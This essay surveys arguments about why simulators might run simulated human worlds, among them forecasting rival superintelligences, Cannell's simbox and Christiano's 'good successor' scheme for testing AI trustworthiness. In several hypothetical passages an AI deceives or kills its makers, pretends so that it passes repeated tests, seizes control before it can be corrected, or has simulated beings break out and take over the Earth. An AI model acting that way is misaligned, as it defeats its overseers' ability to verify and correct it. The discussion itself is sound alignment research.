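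Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, commented on the 2025 post that he had tweeted a very similar idea. In the tweet he called it "a big pile of speculation" that he did not take very seriously, though he thought most simulations of him, if there were any, would be of this kind.

### How many simulations would this take?

A forecast of this kind requires a large sample. If a type of AI appears in about 10% of runs, the simulator needs about 3,500 runs to estimate its share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Rare types, which could still be dangerous, require far more. To find 100 examples of an AI that appears once in a million runs, the simulator needs about 100 million runs per species, or a trillion runs for 10,000 species.

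In their discussion with commenters, Miller and Turchin's argument depends on each simulation needing very few resources compared with the value of the information. Bostrom's figures support this. People live a combined total of about 700 billion years between 1900 and 2050. If simulating a human brain takes as much computation as his high estimate, a planet-sized computer could run that period a trillion times in less than a month. Miller and Turchin imagine a simulator with the resources of thousands of galaxies.

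They also expect the motive to be widespread because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would benefit from knowing who might take them, even if it has no use for nostalgia or entertainment. If most superintelligences are like this, many may need to forecast rivals, while few may be curious about human history.

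That does not guarantee that forecasting accounts for most simulated humans. Suppose that 10,000 species each produce equally many superintelligences, and that every superintelligence runs a trillion forecasting simulations divided equally among the species, so each simulates humans 100 million times. Since humans built only one in 10,000 of the superintelligences, there are a trillion forecasting simulations of humanity for every human-built superintelligence. But if a human-built superintelligence served people who enjoyed simulated history, those people could match that total by running a million similar simulations a year for a million years.

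These numbers are invented, but they show what the comparison depends on. Forecasting has the advantage that almost any superintelligence might want to do it. But a forecast eventually becomes good enough, whereas people keep wanting more entertainment. Halving the error in an estimate takes four times as many runs, and at some point more accuracy won't change how many weapons the simulator builds or what it offers in a negotiation.

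### When the run would end

Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or reset after humans lose control to a superintelligence or ensure that they will never build one. It might also end once humans have guaranteed that they will build only one particular type of superintelligence. In each case the simulator has the result it wanted, and continuing would take computing power that it could use for its own goal.

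A commenter concludes that humans could solve AI alignment and be shut down anyway. If the simulator's motive is forecasting, a successful civilisation is one more result to record. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to the simulator, responds to its authors' own prediction.

They also predict who would notice glitches, meaning visible errors in the simulation. Tolerating some errors would save computing power, but an error that influenced the people building AI would spoil the forecast. A friend at OpenAI should therefore be less likely to notice or accept a real glitch than a friend at the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity with no part in AI development.

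Miller and Turchin call these predictions falsifiable. If humans build a superintelligence and the world carries on for centuries, that counts against the proposal, but nobody inside the simulation could confirm the prediction about its ending, because nobody would be left when it stopped. The prediction about glitches is even harder to test, because Miller and Turchin expect the simulator to hide errors from the people whose reports would matter most.

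### Could it learn the same things another way?

The authors list eight reasons why they might be wrong, and the most serious is that a superintelligence may not need simulations to understand its rivals. Perhaps game theory leads all superintelligences to behave in ways they can predict of each other from first principles. The commenter who brought up single-celled organisms would prepare for war with an unknown superintelligence by building weapons and studying advanced game theory.

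Game theory can show how two parties should bargain once each knows what the other wants and how strong it is, but it can't show whether the other side wants paperclips or thumbtacks. A superintelligence may not need to know this in advance. If it would arm itself to the same degree whatever its neighbours valued, it could wait until it met them and ask, provided it could check the answer. The case for forecasting holds only if some decisions must be made early and would change with the rivals' likely values. Miller and Turchin name military spending as one such decision, but they don't show how much the right amount would vary with those values.

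The reply to the commenter compares the simulations to the long-range bombers the United States sent to photograph Japan in the Second World War. Reconnaissance took few resources compared with the war and was useful alongside weapons. The comparison holds if simulated civilisations reveal something the simulator could not have worked out. The photographs showed the Americans what they could not otherwise see, but a superintelligence can already reason about evolution, psychology and engineering.

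For this reason Miller and Turchin allow that estimating the distribution of AIs directly, without simulating their makers, might be more efficient. Another commenter doubts that humans are clever enough to invent a superintelligence that the simulator has not already seen or thought of. Even so, the simulator might know every type without knowing how often each one appears, which it also wants to learn. But it might need only a few thousand detailed histories to calibrate a statistical model of those frequencies, and that would leave far fewer simulated people than a trillion full runs.

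### Would they ever meet?

The forecast is also worth much less if the simulator will never meet anyone. Miller and Turchin acknowledge that intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that a superintelligence would calculate that it will almost certainly remain alone.

*Aliens and intergalactic spheres of influence* (2021), a blog post about Robin Hanson's work, gives his estimate that our nearest alien neighbours are one to four billion light years away, though its author doesn't fully understand how he arrives at so narrow a range. Hanson's theory concerns "grabby" civilisations, which expand aggressively and take over resources. If two of them started at the same time that far apart and spread at nearly the speed of light, they would meet after half a billion to two billion years, or later allowing for the expansion of space.

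On that estimate, a meeting is likely but distant, which leaves plenty of time to prepare. A superintelligence that expects to exist for many billions of years has reason to care where the border will fall, because that will determine who gets whole galaxies. If civilisations are much further apart than Hanson thinks, expanding space could prevent them from ever meeting, which would remove the military reason for forecasting.

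Acausal trade would still be possible in principle, since it needs no contact. Tallinn and Alexander both had in mind superintelligences that could never reach one another. But besides forecasting what rivals tend to want, each party has to predict whether a particular partner would keep its side of the bargain, and that partner has to be able to predict the same about it. A survey of civilisations that stops before any superintelligence starts running gives at best indirect evidence for these predictions.

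### Does the motive show that the simulator is hostile?

Miller and Turchin argue that paperclip maximizers run most of these simulations. They assume that humans are likely to build one and that humans are a fairly typical technological species, which would make such AIs common. The last possible error they list is that we will not build a paperclip maximizer.

The forecasting motive would still apply despite that mistake. One commenter objects that an aligned superintelligence can also expand through space, and would want an accurate picture of the others it might meet. It has as much reason as a misaligned one to learn about dangerous neighbours, and arguably more, because it has people to protect. The commenter adds that the simulator runs the simulation because it doesn't know what will happen, so being in one tells us little about whether our own AI will be aligned.

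Miller and Turchin treat the suffering in our world as evidence against a kind simulator, as Turchin and colleagues did. Another commenter thinks an aligned AI might run the simulation anyway, because it could fake most of the suffering and fully simulate only the people who directly affect AI development, nearly all of whom arguably have lives worth living.

Other commenters suggest motives other than preparing for rivals. One proposes that a civilisation trying to solve philosophy might want to see how others approach it, in case its own methods have a blind spot. It might leave some of its simulated civilisations without help so that they develop ideas independently. Another commenter replies that many badly informed civilisations seem a poor source of philosophy, and that the simulators would do better to share what they know.

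The forecasting motive therefore leaves the simulator's character open. If nine in ten expanding superintelligences have arbitrary goals, the rest are aligned, and each runs the same number of simulations, nine in ten of these simulations belong to an AI that is indifferent to the people inside. If each aligned AI runs only a tenth as many as each of the others, the figure rises to about 99%. Both results assume that aligned AIs are rare. If half were aligned and ran as many simulations as the rest, a simulated civilisation would have an even chance of having a simulator that shared some of its own makers' concern for living beings.

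## Why might simulators build or test an AI inside a simulated human world?

Some simulators might want an AI built by simulated humans for their own use, unlike a superintelligence that runs simulations to forecast its rivals, which has no use for such AIs. Such a simulator might be a civilisation with enormous computers that would like a superintelligence to help run its affairs but doesn't know how to make one it can trust. Experimenting in its own world is dangerous, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals could seize control before anyone could correct the mistake.

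A civilisation can survive building a dangerous AI many times if it does so inside a closed simulation. It runs a history that leads up to AI, lets the people in it build one, and watches how the AI treats them once it is strong enough to do as it pleases. If the AI deceives or kills its makers, the simulators reject the design and run another history. If the AI treats them well, and the same design does so in other histories too, the simulators can use it in their own world.

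Simulators could get an AI for their own use by copying the finished AI, with everything it learned among humans, or by repeating the method that produced it and raising a new AI among themselves. If they are nothing like us, an AI devoted to humans might be of little use to them, but a method that reliably produces an AI devoted to its makers would still be useful. The simulators could therefore learn from the experiment without sharing human values, by checking whether the AI serves the values of its makers, whatever those are.

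### What the humans are for

If the simulators have no good AI design of their own, simulating a world with many competing laboratories is one way to look for one. If they already have a design and only want to see how it behaves, they could insert it into the simulated world and let an engineer there believe she had invented it. The simulated people would then have to seem capable of inventing the AI, but they wouldn't need to be able to do it.

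Simulated humans could also produce the text the AI learns from. Today's language models learn largely from what people have written, and simulators might want to train their AI on a similar record of arguments, laws, jokes and apologies. Simulated people would write about the world they share with the AI, while the simulators' own books would describe a different world and contradict what the AI could observe.

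Most importantly, the humans are the people the AI could wrong. How the AI treats them is informative only if they have interests of their own and can lose something. They should also be difficult to serve, because real makers disagree, change their minds, give badly worded instructions and believe convincing lies. Behaving well towards humans who always agreed and were never wrong would be much easier than behaving well in the situations that worry the simulators.

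The AI must also have power over the simulated humans. While its makers can still switch it off, even a selfish AI has a reason to behave well. The simulators learn much more from what it does once nobody in the simulated world can stop it, so they have to continue the run past the point where Miller and Turchin expect a forecaster to stop.

All this makes it harder to save computing power by simulating people crudely. Hanson's party guest might not notice that a distant crowd consists of extras, but a superintelligence could study brain scans, medical records and millions of private conversations. If crude substitutes would reveal the simulation, a simulator building an AI may need to give full minds to a larger share of the population than a storyteller would.

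### Cannell's simbox

Humans have considered doing something similar to their own AIs. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, set out a detailed plan in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). He expects human-level AI to come from deep learning, in which large networks learn from experience, and to resemble the brain in important ways. Engineers choose the structure of these networks and how they learn, but don't write their values line by line. Cannell therefore proposes to handle alignment the way engineers handle other abilities, by building a good test, trying many designs and improving the ones that do best.

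The test is a simbox, short for simulation sandbox, a virtual world in which AIs grow up, learn and live alongside one another. Cannell wants to find a trait called LOVE, which stands for learning others' values or empowerment. Empowerment here means a person's ability to bring about many different futures. An AI that cares about people's empowerment will try to keep their options open, which does them some good even if it has misjudged what they want.

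Cannell would raise AIs in a simulated world set in something like a historical or fantasy age, without computers or any information about our world. The AIs would have no concept of a computer program, so they would have no reason to suspect that they were programs under observation. If one of them shared its food in a famine, the researchers could take this as evidence of its character rather than an attempt to impress them.

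The researchers would measure how capable each design was and how much its AIs did for others. They would need to measure both, because a capable AI would be dangerous if it were selfish, and an incompetent one would be of little use even if it were kind. A design that did well could go on to harder tests and eventually be used in the real world, where an AI built on it would learn about real people and their values.

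Our world would be a strange choice for simulators following this plan closely, because it is full of computers and its inhabitants write books about whether they are in a simulation. But a simulator might choose a world like ours anyway, because Cannell's setting has a limitation. His AIs live among their equals and have never met the people who made them. Their behaviour shows how they treat those equals, but gives only indirect evidence of how a superintelligence would treat weaker beings who created it and still hope to control it. To observe that directly, a simulator needs a world whose inhabitants can build AI, and such people will also know what a simulation is.

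We could also be the AIs in the simbox, since a simulated human is, from the outside, a program running on a computer. The simulators might then be more interested in how we treat one another than in any machine we build.

### Christiano's search for a worthy successor

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took that possibility further in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI is morally valuable. He asks whether it could still be good to leave the universe to an AI that isn't trying to do what its makers want. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* describes the question as whether such an AI could have moral value "even by our lights".

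Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction counts as worth nothing, a good successor has to be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. Something that turned the galaxy into paperclips would fail. A civilisation of decent aliens might pass, and Christiano describes a deliberately implausible way to get one:

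1. Start a simulation of a planet like Earth.
2. Wait, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces intelligent beings and they produce a civilisation.
3. When they are slightly less advanced than the simulators, show them the real world and hand it over to them.

In this scheme, the simulated people are the AI. They would have less advanced technology than the simulators but could soon overtake them, because they run on computers and might think a thousand times faster. An ecological disaster outside the simulation would threaten them less than it would the simulators. They would also find it easier to control any AI they built, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did.

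If every civilisation did this, Christiano says, each would give up its own planet and receive another from whoever was simulating it, and all of them would avoid the 10% risk of extinction. But a selfish civilisation could accept a new planet and keep its old one too. Christiano therefore proposes that simulators test the simulated people before releasing them, and hand over control only to a civilisation that would do the same for others in its position.

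The test has to happen under realistic conditions, so the simulated people must believe they evolved naturally. That requires a convincing fossil record and sky, though the simulators could have evolved the people in some quicker way and then moved them into the simulated world. Christiano notes that we can't rule out being the ones tested.

The simulators could run this test by faking the simulations it seems to require. A generous civilisation is one that would run a simulation of its own and hand over control to the people inside, so checking for generosity seems to require a simulation within the simulation, and another within that, each of which would have to be smaller than the one containing it. But simulating a scientist who believes she has just seen the output of a gigantic computation takes about as much computing power as simulating any other scientist, whether or not the computation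 took place. The simulators can therefore show her a forged result and see what she decides.

In that case, the simulators would be extrapolating from staged decisions to what a whole alien society would do. Christiano thinks they could run many individuals and groups through the relevant choices, and that for a world like ours they might never need a population above 100,000, about one eighty-thousandth of the number of people alive today. If he is right, this version of the building motive could explain many simulations but few simulated people.

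Christiano doesn't recommend the scheme, which he calls insane and intractable. He would much prefer an aligned AI, because its makers could take their time deciding what they wanted from the universe. He uses the scheme to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, which makes finding one a possible plan B. If forced to guess, he would say a good choice of successor could recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, but he thinks more reflection could move that figure to zero or above 90%.

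### How many worlds would it take?

Christiano notes that if only 10% of civilisations are willing to take part in the exchange, simulators should expect to simulate ten to find one. The same reasoning applies to simulators who want an AI that humans build. If one history in 1,000 produces a trustworthy AI, they need to run about 3,000 histories for a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Recognising a trustworthy AI takes more work. Suppose the simulators run 100,000 such histories, of which 100 produce a trustworthy AI, and their test passes all of those but also 5% of the others. Nearly 5,000 untrustworthy AIs then pass, making up about 98% of all those that pass. If the simulators put every AI that passed through two more tests with the same error rate, only about a dozen untrustworthy ones remain alongside the 100 trustworthy ones.

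But repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. An AI that passed by luck will probably fail next time, but one that is pretending may pass every time. This is why Cannell cares so much about what his AIs know.

With these invented numbers, a simulator trying to build an AI might need only thousands or millions of runs, because it can stop once it has an AI it trusts, while a forecaster might want a trillion. For the building motive to account for as many simulated people as the forecasting motive, many more civilisations would have to act on it, or good designs would have to be extremely rare.

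### Couldn't the simulators check the AI directly?

One objection is that a civilisation that can deceive a superintelligence about the nature of its world seems too capable to need the experiment. The simulators would have to keep everything the AI observes consistent, from particle physics to old newspapers, while it looks for mistakes. If they can do that, they should also be able to work out what the AI will do by examining its program.

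Examining a program is also much safer than running it, because a printout of a superintelligence's code can sit on a desk without hurting anybody. Good programmers usually choose a structure they can understand, rather than writing something at random and running it to see what it does. For some programs, they can prove in advance that a certain kind of failure will never happen. On this view, people test things by simulation because they are barely clever enough to program computers, and a more advanced civilisation would build an AI it already knew was safe.

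One reply appeals to Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. This doesn't settle the matter, because the simulators don't have to judge every program. They can restrict themselves to programs whose behaviour they can prove, as long as at least one of these is a superintelligence that does what they want.

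Nobody knows whether simulators could find a proof that an AI would treat its makers well. A programmer can state exactly, and sometimes prove, that a program never divides by zero, but good treatment is much harder to define, and the AI might have to provide it in situations that its makers never imagined. The problem is harder still if superintelligence comes from training, as today's AI does, because engineers then specify the learning process and only partly understand the resulting network.

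The deception also requires less cleverness than the objection implies. If a simulator computes a world from fixed laws, the observations will agree with one another automatically, so it doesn't have to invent each one. Those laws could be much simpler than the laws of the simulators' own world. People who have never seen base reality have nothing to compare their physics with, and might find a crude world impressively detailed. A simulator that saves computing power by leaving things out takes a bigger risk, because it has to guess where a superintelligence will look.

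Simulating a world with a superintelligence in it requires running the superintelligence, so the simulators must already be able to make one or let one develop. The experiment would still be worth running if making a superintelligence is fairly easy but making a trustworthy one is hard.

### Why the computers might come first

A civilisation could develop the computing power to simulate a human world before or after it solves alignment. More computing power lets it run larger searches and longer simulations without understanding the minds they produce. Evolution produced human beings without anyone understanding how their minds worked, and a civilisation that has learned to repeat that process on a computer may be no better than we are at proving what an intelligent program will do.

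The simulation wouldn't need a computer the size of a planet, either. If a planet-sized computer could simulate the people of 1900 to 2050 a trillion times in less than a month, one with a trillionth of its capacity could simulate them once in the same time. The AI's own thinking would require more computation, perhaps a great deal more, but a civilisation could have enough computing power long before it had most of the technology that physics allows.

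Some humans have already considered using simulation as a fallback if they conclude that alignment is intractable. *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* describes a series of training environments that would replicate the evolution of social beings, including the features of our past that seem most likely to have shaped our values. As the simulated beings approached human ability, researchers might modify them or breed them selectively to bring their values slightly closer to ours.

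The beings would then become superintelligent, break out of the simulation and take over the Earth before anyone built a worse AI by other means. The plan assumes that humanlike aliens, after careful reflection, would want something much closer to what we want than an unaligned AI would. Its proponents would turn to simulation out of desperation, because they could not build a safe AI directly.

Simulators could build an AI inside a simulated human world, but such simulators might be uncommon. A civilisation has a reason to run these experiments only while it has enough computing power and has not yet solved alignment. Some civilisations will solve alignment first, and others will build an unsafe AI in their own world before they can run the experiment. In *A robust pointer to human values*, Green, Gurkenglas and colleagues design an AI goal that relies on such simulators existing somewhere,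 but they concede that hostile superintelligences plausibly vastly outnumber these simulators.

How rare these experiments are depends on how long civilisations have the computers to run them but have not solved alignment. If alignment takes a few decades longer than the computers, there may be time for only a few experiments. If verifying a superintelligence is close to impossible, a cautious civilisation might refuse to build one at home for a million years, and it would have good reason to keep experimenting throughout. The direct-verification objection is strongest if any advanced society solves alignment quickly, but there is no evidence yet of how hard alignment is for anyone.

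### Observing and building compared

A single run could serve both to build an AI and to observe one. Simulators who want to build an AI still learn from one they reject, and simulators who want to observe might decide to keep an unusually good one. The table describes simulators who have only one of these purposes.

| | Observing simulator | Building simulator |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants out of the run | Knowledge of how a history goes, or the enjoyment of watching or joining in | An AI it can trust, or a reliable verdict on a design |
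| When the run has served its purpose | When the outcome under study is clear or the story is over; for a forecaster of rivals, this may be before anyone switches the AI on | When the AI has had enough power over its makers, for long enough, to show how it treats them |
| What counts as spoiling it | A change that makes the history unrepresentative, or an error that ruins the story | A clue that lets the AI behave well for the simulators' benefit, or a way for it to act outside the simulation before they trust it |
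| What the AI is to the simulator | A data point, or part of the scenery | The product, or a prototype that failed |

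## Does anything we observe show which motive is at work?

Simulators with different motives would tend to create different worlds. A storyteller would favour dramatic lives, a historian would include ordinary ones, and a superintelligence forecasting its rivals would concentrate on the people who build AI. If we are in a simulation, we might therefore guess its purpose from what we see. Three observations look promising as clues: we may live shortly before people build advanced AI, some of us are extraordinarily important, and there is a lot of suffering.

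An observation is evidence for a motive if people simulated for that motive are more likely to make it than people simulated for other motives. But the number of people simulated for each motive also matters. In an essay on simulation arguments, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a terrible cook who pays no attention to cooking. If people in the original world go on to make enough simulated cooking shows, even this person could be more likely to live in one of those shows than in the original world. Similarly, if entertainers simulate 1,000 times as many people as historians do, but a life like ours is 100 times rarer among the people simulated for entertainment, we would still be ten times as likely to exist for entertainment as for history.

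### Living just before advanced AI

*Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, a short online essay that its author calls very speculative, argues that people involved in AI at this early stage should become more confident that they are in a simulation. It reasons that such involvement is very unlikely for someone outside a simulation but likely for someone inside one.

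The essay uses a thought experiment to show that the first probability is low. A soul is about to wake up as a random one of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived so far. It knows that people will eventually create a superintelligence that colonises the universe, by far the most consequential event in their history. The chance that it wakes up as one of the first 1,000 people trying to influence that event is one in 100 million.

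The second probability is high only if simulators take a special interest in those 1,000 people. The author suggests that a superintelligence would want to learn about other AIs, a motive Miller and Turchin also propose, and would rerun thoughts more often the more they affected the outcome. On this view, people trying to make AI safe should appear in more simulations than engineers trying to make it more capable, because the engineers have less effect on what the AI ends up like. The claim about engineers is doubtful, since an engineer who changes how an AI learns may also change its goals.

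Some readers of the essay objected that every life is improbable in some way. Any number picked at random from an enormous range was very unlikely to come up, but some number had to. Similarly, a man called Alex shouldn't be amazed that his name is Alex. The author replied that a soul looking down on the world would notice the people who influence the most important event in history, but wouldn't single out Alex for his name. This reply works only if AI turns out to be that important. As one reader pointed out, people in many fields think they are about to influence such an event, and most of them must be wrong.

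Another reader suggested an explanation that doesn't involve simulations. In some universes, AIs may spread so quickly that they prevent any new life from developing, leaving few observers like us there. Most observers like us would then live in universes where some catastrophe usually destroys civilisations before they can build such an AI. Nearly everyone who thought about these questions would live shortly before the catastrophe.

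### How much depends on the simulators' interest in our period

Being alive now is less remarkable than being one of 1,000 pioneers, because the 8 billion people alive today are about 8% of the 100 billion who have ever lived. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this observation can establish.

Suppose that a person who doesn't yet know when they live thinks there is a 20% chance that they are in a simulation. Suppose also that 10% of simulated people are in simulations that cover only our period, and that the rest are in simulations of the whole of human history up to now. Imagine 1,000 people in these proportions:

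- Of the 800 people who are not simulated, 64 live in our period.
- Of the 200 who are simulated, 20 are in simulations of our period alone. About 14 of the other 180 also live in our period.

So about 34 of the 98 people in our period are simulated, and a person who learns that they live in it should raise their estimate of the probability that they are simulated from 20% to 35%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

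| Share of simulated people who are in simulations of our period alone | Chance that a simulated person lives in our period | Chance of being simulated, for someone in our period | Chance, if simulated, of being in a simulation of our period alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% | 22% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% | 35% | 58% |
| 50% | 54% | 63% | 93% |
| 90% | 91% | 74% | 99% |

Living in our period could also be evidence against being simulated. If half of all simulated people were in simulations of ancient Rome or the Napoleonic Wars, and the rest were in simulations of the whole of history, only 4% of simulated people would live in our period. Learning that we live in it would then reduce the chance that we are simulated from 20% to 11%.

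The shares in the first column are assumptions about what simulators want to simulate, and nobody has measured them. The calculation shows what follows if simulators are fascinated by the years before advanced AI, but it gives us no reason to believe they are. It also has to start from an estimate that ignores when we live. Someone who arrived at 20% by thinking about simulations of the early computer age has already used that evidence and shouldn't count it again.

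Even if we were sure our simulators had chosen this period, we wouldn't know why. A historian of technology, a storyteller, a forecaster and a civilisation looking for a trustworthy AI might all choose the same few decades.

### Finding oneself unusually important

Bostrom discusses a similar argument in his FAQ under the question "What if one is Elon Musk?" An extremely prominent person might wonder whether being that person, out of the billions alive, is more than a coincidence. Simulators are probably more interested in world-historical figures than in the average person. If some of their simulations give full minds only to a few such figures, famous people account for a disproportionate share of all human experience. Bostrom says this could give a famous person a reason to suspect they are in a simulation beyond the one everybody has, though he calls the reasoning "murky".

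Carlsmith doubts that the extra reason matters much. He compares Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that something, such as extinction or a lack of interest, prevents large numbers of simulations. If nothing does, simulators run 1,000 simulations of everybody and another million in which only Trump has a full mind. The janitor should then put his chance of being simulated at 39.96%, and Trump should put his at 39.99996%. The extra million simulations make almost no difference because the first thousand already bring the janitor's chance close to the 40% limit.

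Trump could go above 40% only if his fame were a reason to doubt that anything prevents simulations. Carlsmith considers two ways to argue for this:

- **A random person is more likely to be Trump in a world full of Trump simulations.** But such a world probably also contains vast numbers of advanced beings who don't seem to live in early human history at all. If Trump could have been any of them, then finding himself in early history is evidence against that world.
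- **A world is more likely to be real the more people it contains in one's own position.** But a world with many simulations also contains many copies of the janitor, so he should become more confident as well.

The calculation about our period is open to the first of these replies, because it counts only the people who have lived so far.

Carlsmith suspects that people are reasoning more simply. To them, being Trump seems very unlikely if things are normal and a little less unlikely if something weird is happening, and people whose friends talk about simulations think of a simulation as the weird explanation. But he allows that a simulated person might learn something from their fame about what type of simulation they are in. With the numbers above, if Trump is simulated, the odds are 1,000 to one that he is in one of the simulations made for him alone.

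That still leaves his simulators' purpose open. They might be biographers studying his decisions, or one of them might be playing him for an evening, like Hanson's guest who wants to be a film star. A simulator forecasting AI might be more interested in an obscure engineer whose choice of training method determined a later AI's goals. But the engineer probably wouldn't know how important that choice was, so he would have no reason to feel singled out.

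### Suffering and kind simulators

Simulators who cared about us and could create any world they liked would probably make one with much less suffering than ours. Indifferent simulators would have no reason to prevent pain, so their world would probably contain as much as their purpose happened to produce. Cruel simulators would presumably make most people's lives worse than they are. The mix of good and bad we see therefore counts against kind simulators with a free choice, counts somewhat against cruel ones, and is roughly what indifferent ones might produce. *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) argues that, in a simulation, all the badness of the world would seem to reflect "intentional cruelty or callous disregard".

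Suffering mainly makes it less likely that the simulators created our world for our benefit. Even if it suggests that they are indifferent to us, that doesn't show their motive, because a forecaster, a careless historian and a company selling adventures could all be indifferent to the people they simulate.

Philosophy Bear, a pseudonymous blogger, asks whether the simulators could still be good people, meaning people who don't cause others substantial harm without a strong enough justification. Much of the suffering may never have happened. People in a simulation can't be sure that its past matched the records, and the simulators may have simulated the most miserable lives only sparsely. The simulators could then have much less suffering to justify. They would still have to justify the pain that each of us has felt, though, and the true amount of suffering could also be larger than it appears.

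The suffering might also be necessary for the simulation's purpose. Philosophy Bear imagines a simulator defending herself. She says she is running the simulation to find something out, and perpetual bliss would ruin the result. Her computing power is limited, and she would lose her funding if she used it to make people happy instead. But she has made sure that every life is worth living, or at least that human life contains more good than bad overall, and we would not have existed otherwise.

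This defence suits some motives better than others. A historian can't study a famine without hunger. Simulators who want to resurrect the dead may have to reproduce the experiences that made each person who they were, including the terrible ones. But an entertaining story probably doesn't need millions of real victims, because actors without feelings could play most of them. If our simulators are kind, they probably have a purpose that requires an accurate history.

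Finally, the simulators might make up for the suffering later. Philosophy Bear suggests that if they are kind and regard death as a harm, they may move people to an afterlife, especially those whose lives were not worth living. They might have created us for our own sake. A civilisation that valued variety as well as happiness could first create every sort of blissful life it could think of. When it ran out, it might create people with harder lives, who would have different personalities, and give them a good existence afterwards.

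Nobody inside the simulation can check for an afterlife, and a long enough one could make up for almost any amount of pain. Someone who explains suffering this way can keep believing the simulators are kind however bad the world gets, but then can't treat the good things in the world as evidence of kindness. Philosophy Bear concludes that what we see is compatible with benign, indifferent or cruel simulators.

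### Natural evil as a choice by the simulators

Philosophers of religion have used simulations to explain why a good God would allow natural evil, which is suffering from causes such as earthquakes and disease rather than human wrongdoing. Dainton (2018) argues in *Natural evil* that the problem seems intractable only because our technology is still primitive. More advanced civilisations could create worlds, and the creators might be neither all-powerful nor perfectly good. Dainton compares our diseases to the violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* video games, for which the designers are responsible. If simulators chose the settings that produce disease in our world, they, rather than God, are to blame for it.

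*The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups this idea with older attempts to trace natural evil to free creatures, such as the first humans or fallen angels. In 2021 the philosopher Dustin Crummett defended Dainton's version by comparing it with these rivals. He argued partly from how precisely the laws of nature seem to suit life. By one estimate he cites, changing the strength of gravity by one part in 10^60 would have prevented life. He argued that if angels and demons had fought over the laws, each side wanting a very different universe, we wouldn't expect such precision, just as two people fighting over the dials of a complicated radio would probably end up with static.

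This problem would not arise if the simulators got the world they were aiming for. Crummett adds that they may have been indifferent rather than benevolent or malicious, which would account for the mixture of good and evil. Or they may have been reckless. Perhaps they didn't realise that we would be conscious, but they must have known there was some chance of it and went ahead anyway.

This explanation attributes natural evil to wrongdoing, so it works only if the simulators did something wrong. It conflicts with any defence on which they had a good enough reason for the suffering. It also fits badly with a faithful simulation of the past. Dainton notes that humans have one copy of a gene that suppresses tumours, while elephants have twenty and rarely get cancer. Simulators designing humans from scratch could have given us twenty. But simulators recreating their own history would have to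 give us one copy if their ancestors had one, and cancer would already have existed in their world. If that world wasn't itself a simulation, God would still be responsible for the cancer.

Dainton and Crummett's explanation therefore works best if the simulators added natural evils that the original world lacked. A storyteller might do this for drama, or an experimenter to see how people cope with disaster. Both philosophers argue that someone who already believes in a good God has a reason to take the possibility of such simulators seriously, but neither claims to have found evidence for them.

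### Can people in a simulation trust the evidence?

All these inferences use what we know about people, computers and the universe to draw conclusions about the world outside, so Birch's objection to selective doubt applies to them too. He thinks that Bostrom's argument depends on the first two of these claims, while the third makes them inconsistent:

1. We have good evidence about the physical limits of computers.
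2. We have no evidence that bears on whether we are simulated, such as evidence that our hands are made of flesh.
3. Our evidence about our own bodies is at least as good as our evidence about the limits of computers.

Without the first claim, we have no reason to think that anyone could run huge numbers of simulations. Without the second, we have better information about our own case, so we shouldn't base our confidence on the share of people who are simulated. Bostrom therefore has to reject the third claim, but Birch sees no good reason for doing so.

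A simulated person can safely infer only one thing about computing outside the simulation, which is that somebody managed to run at least one simulation. A computer can't simulate one more powerful than itself, but Birch argues that the simulators don't need to simulate a powerful computer. They only have to give one observer the experience of reading about it. The real laws of physics might be so restrictive that simulating a single person takes a computer the size of a galaxy.

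Birch allows one exception. Suppose we knew that a simulated person had exactly the same experiences as an unsimulated one, whose experiences were accurate. We could then trust our picture of the world even if we didn't know which of the two we were. But if their experiences differed only in the colour of bananas, we could no longer be sure what colour bananas are. To infer the simulators' motives from human ones, we would need a similar reason to think that simulated people get an accurate impression of what simulators are like.

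The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we should have any prior view of the simulators' aims and interests, or even assume that the computers had makers.

### Bostrom's two cases

Bostrom replies that at least one of his three alternatives holds whether or not we are simulated. If we are simulated, the third holds. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound, so at least one of the three holds.

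Birch thinks this establishes less than Bostrom needs. He changes Bostrom's DNA example so that only non-carriers are reliably told how many people carry the sequence. He argues that it then isn't obvious that someone who hears "60%" should be at least 60% confident of carrying it. A reader of Birch's paper disagreed, reasoning that the person should be 60% confident if the figure is right and must be a carrier if it is wrong, so averaging the two cases can't give less than 60%. Birch replied that he could avoid the problem by stating his principle more carefully.

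The calculation leaves out how likely a carrier is to hear that figure. If carriers were always told a number below 10%, anyone who heard "60%" would know that they were not a carrier. Similarly, our evidence that vast simulations are possible raises the probability that we are simulated only if simulators often give such evidence to the people they simulate, which depends on what the simulators want.

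Carlsmith similarly objects that in Bostrom's second case we are not in a simulation, so nothing that follows from it can make it more likely that we are. But he thinks there is a better way to justify doubting some of our beliefs and not others. In his example, before you are born, an angel describes a world with one original 21st century and nine simulated ones, shows you a photograph of a bookshelf, and asks which of the ten centuries it will turn up in. You have no reason to favour the original. If you later find yourself looking at that bookshelf and believe the world is as the angel described, you should be no more than 10% confident that you are in the original.

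This works because the angel has already described the whole world, including the simulations. To estimate the simulators' motives in the same way, we would have to decide beforehand how likely a world run by historians is, compared with one run by forecasters or by something we can't imagine. Carlsmith is wary of such comparisons, because it is often unclear which possible worlds are similar enough to weight equally.

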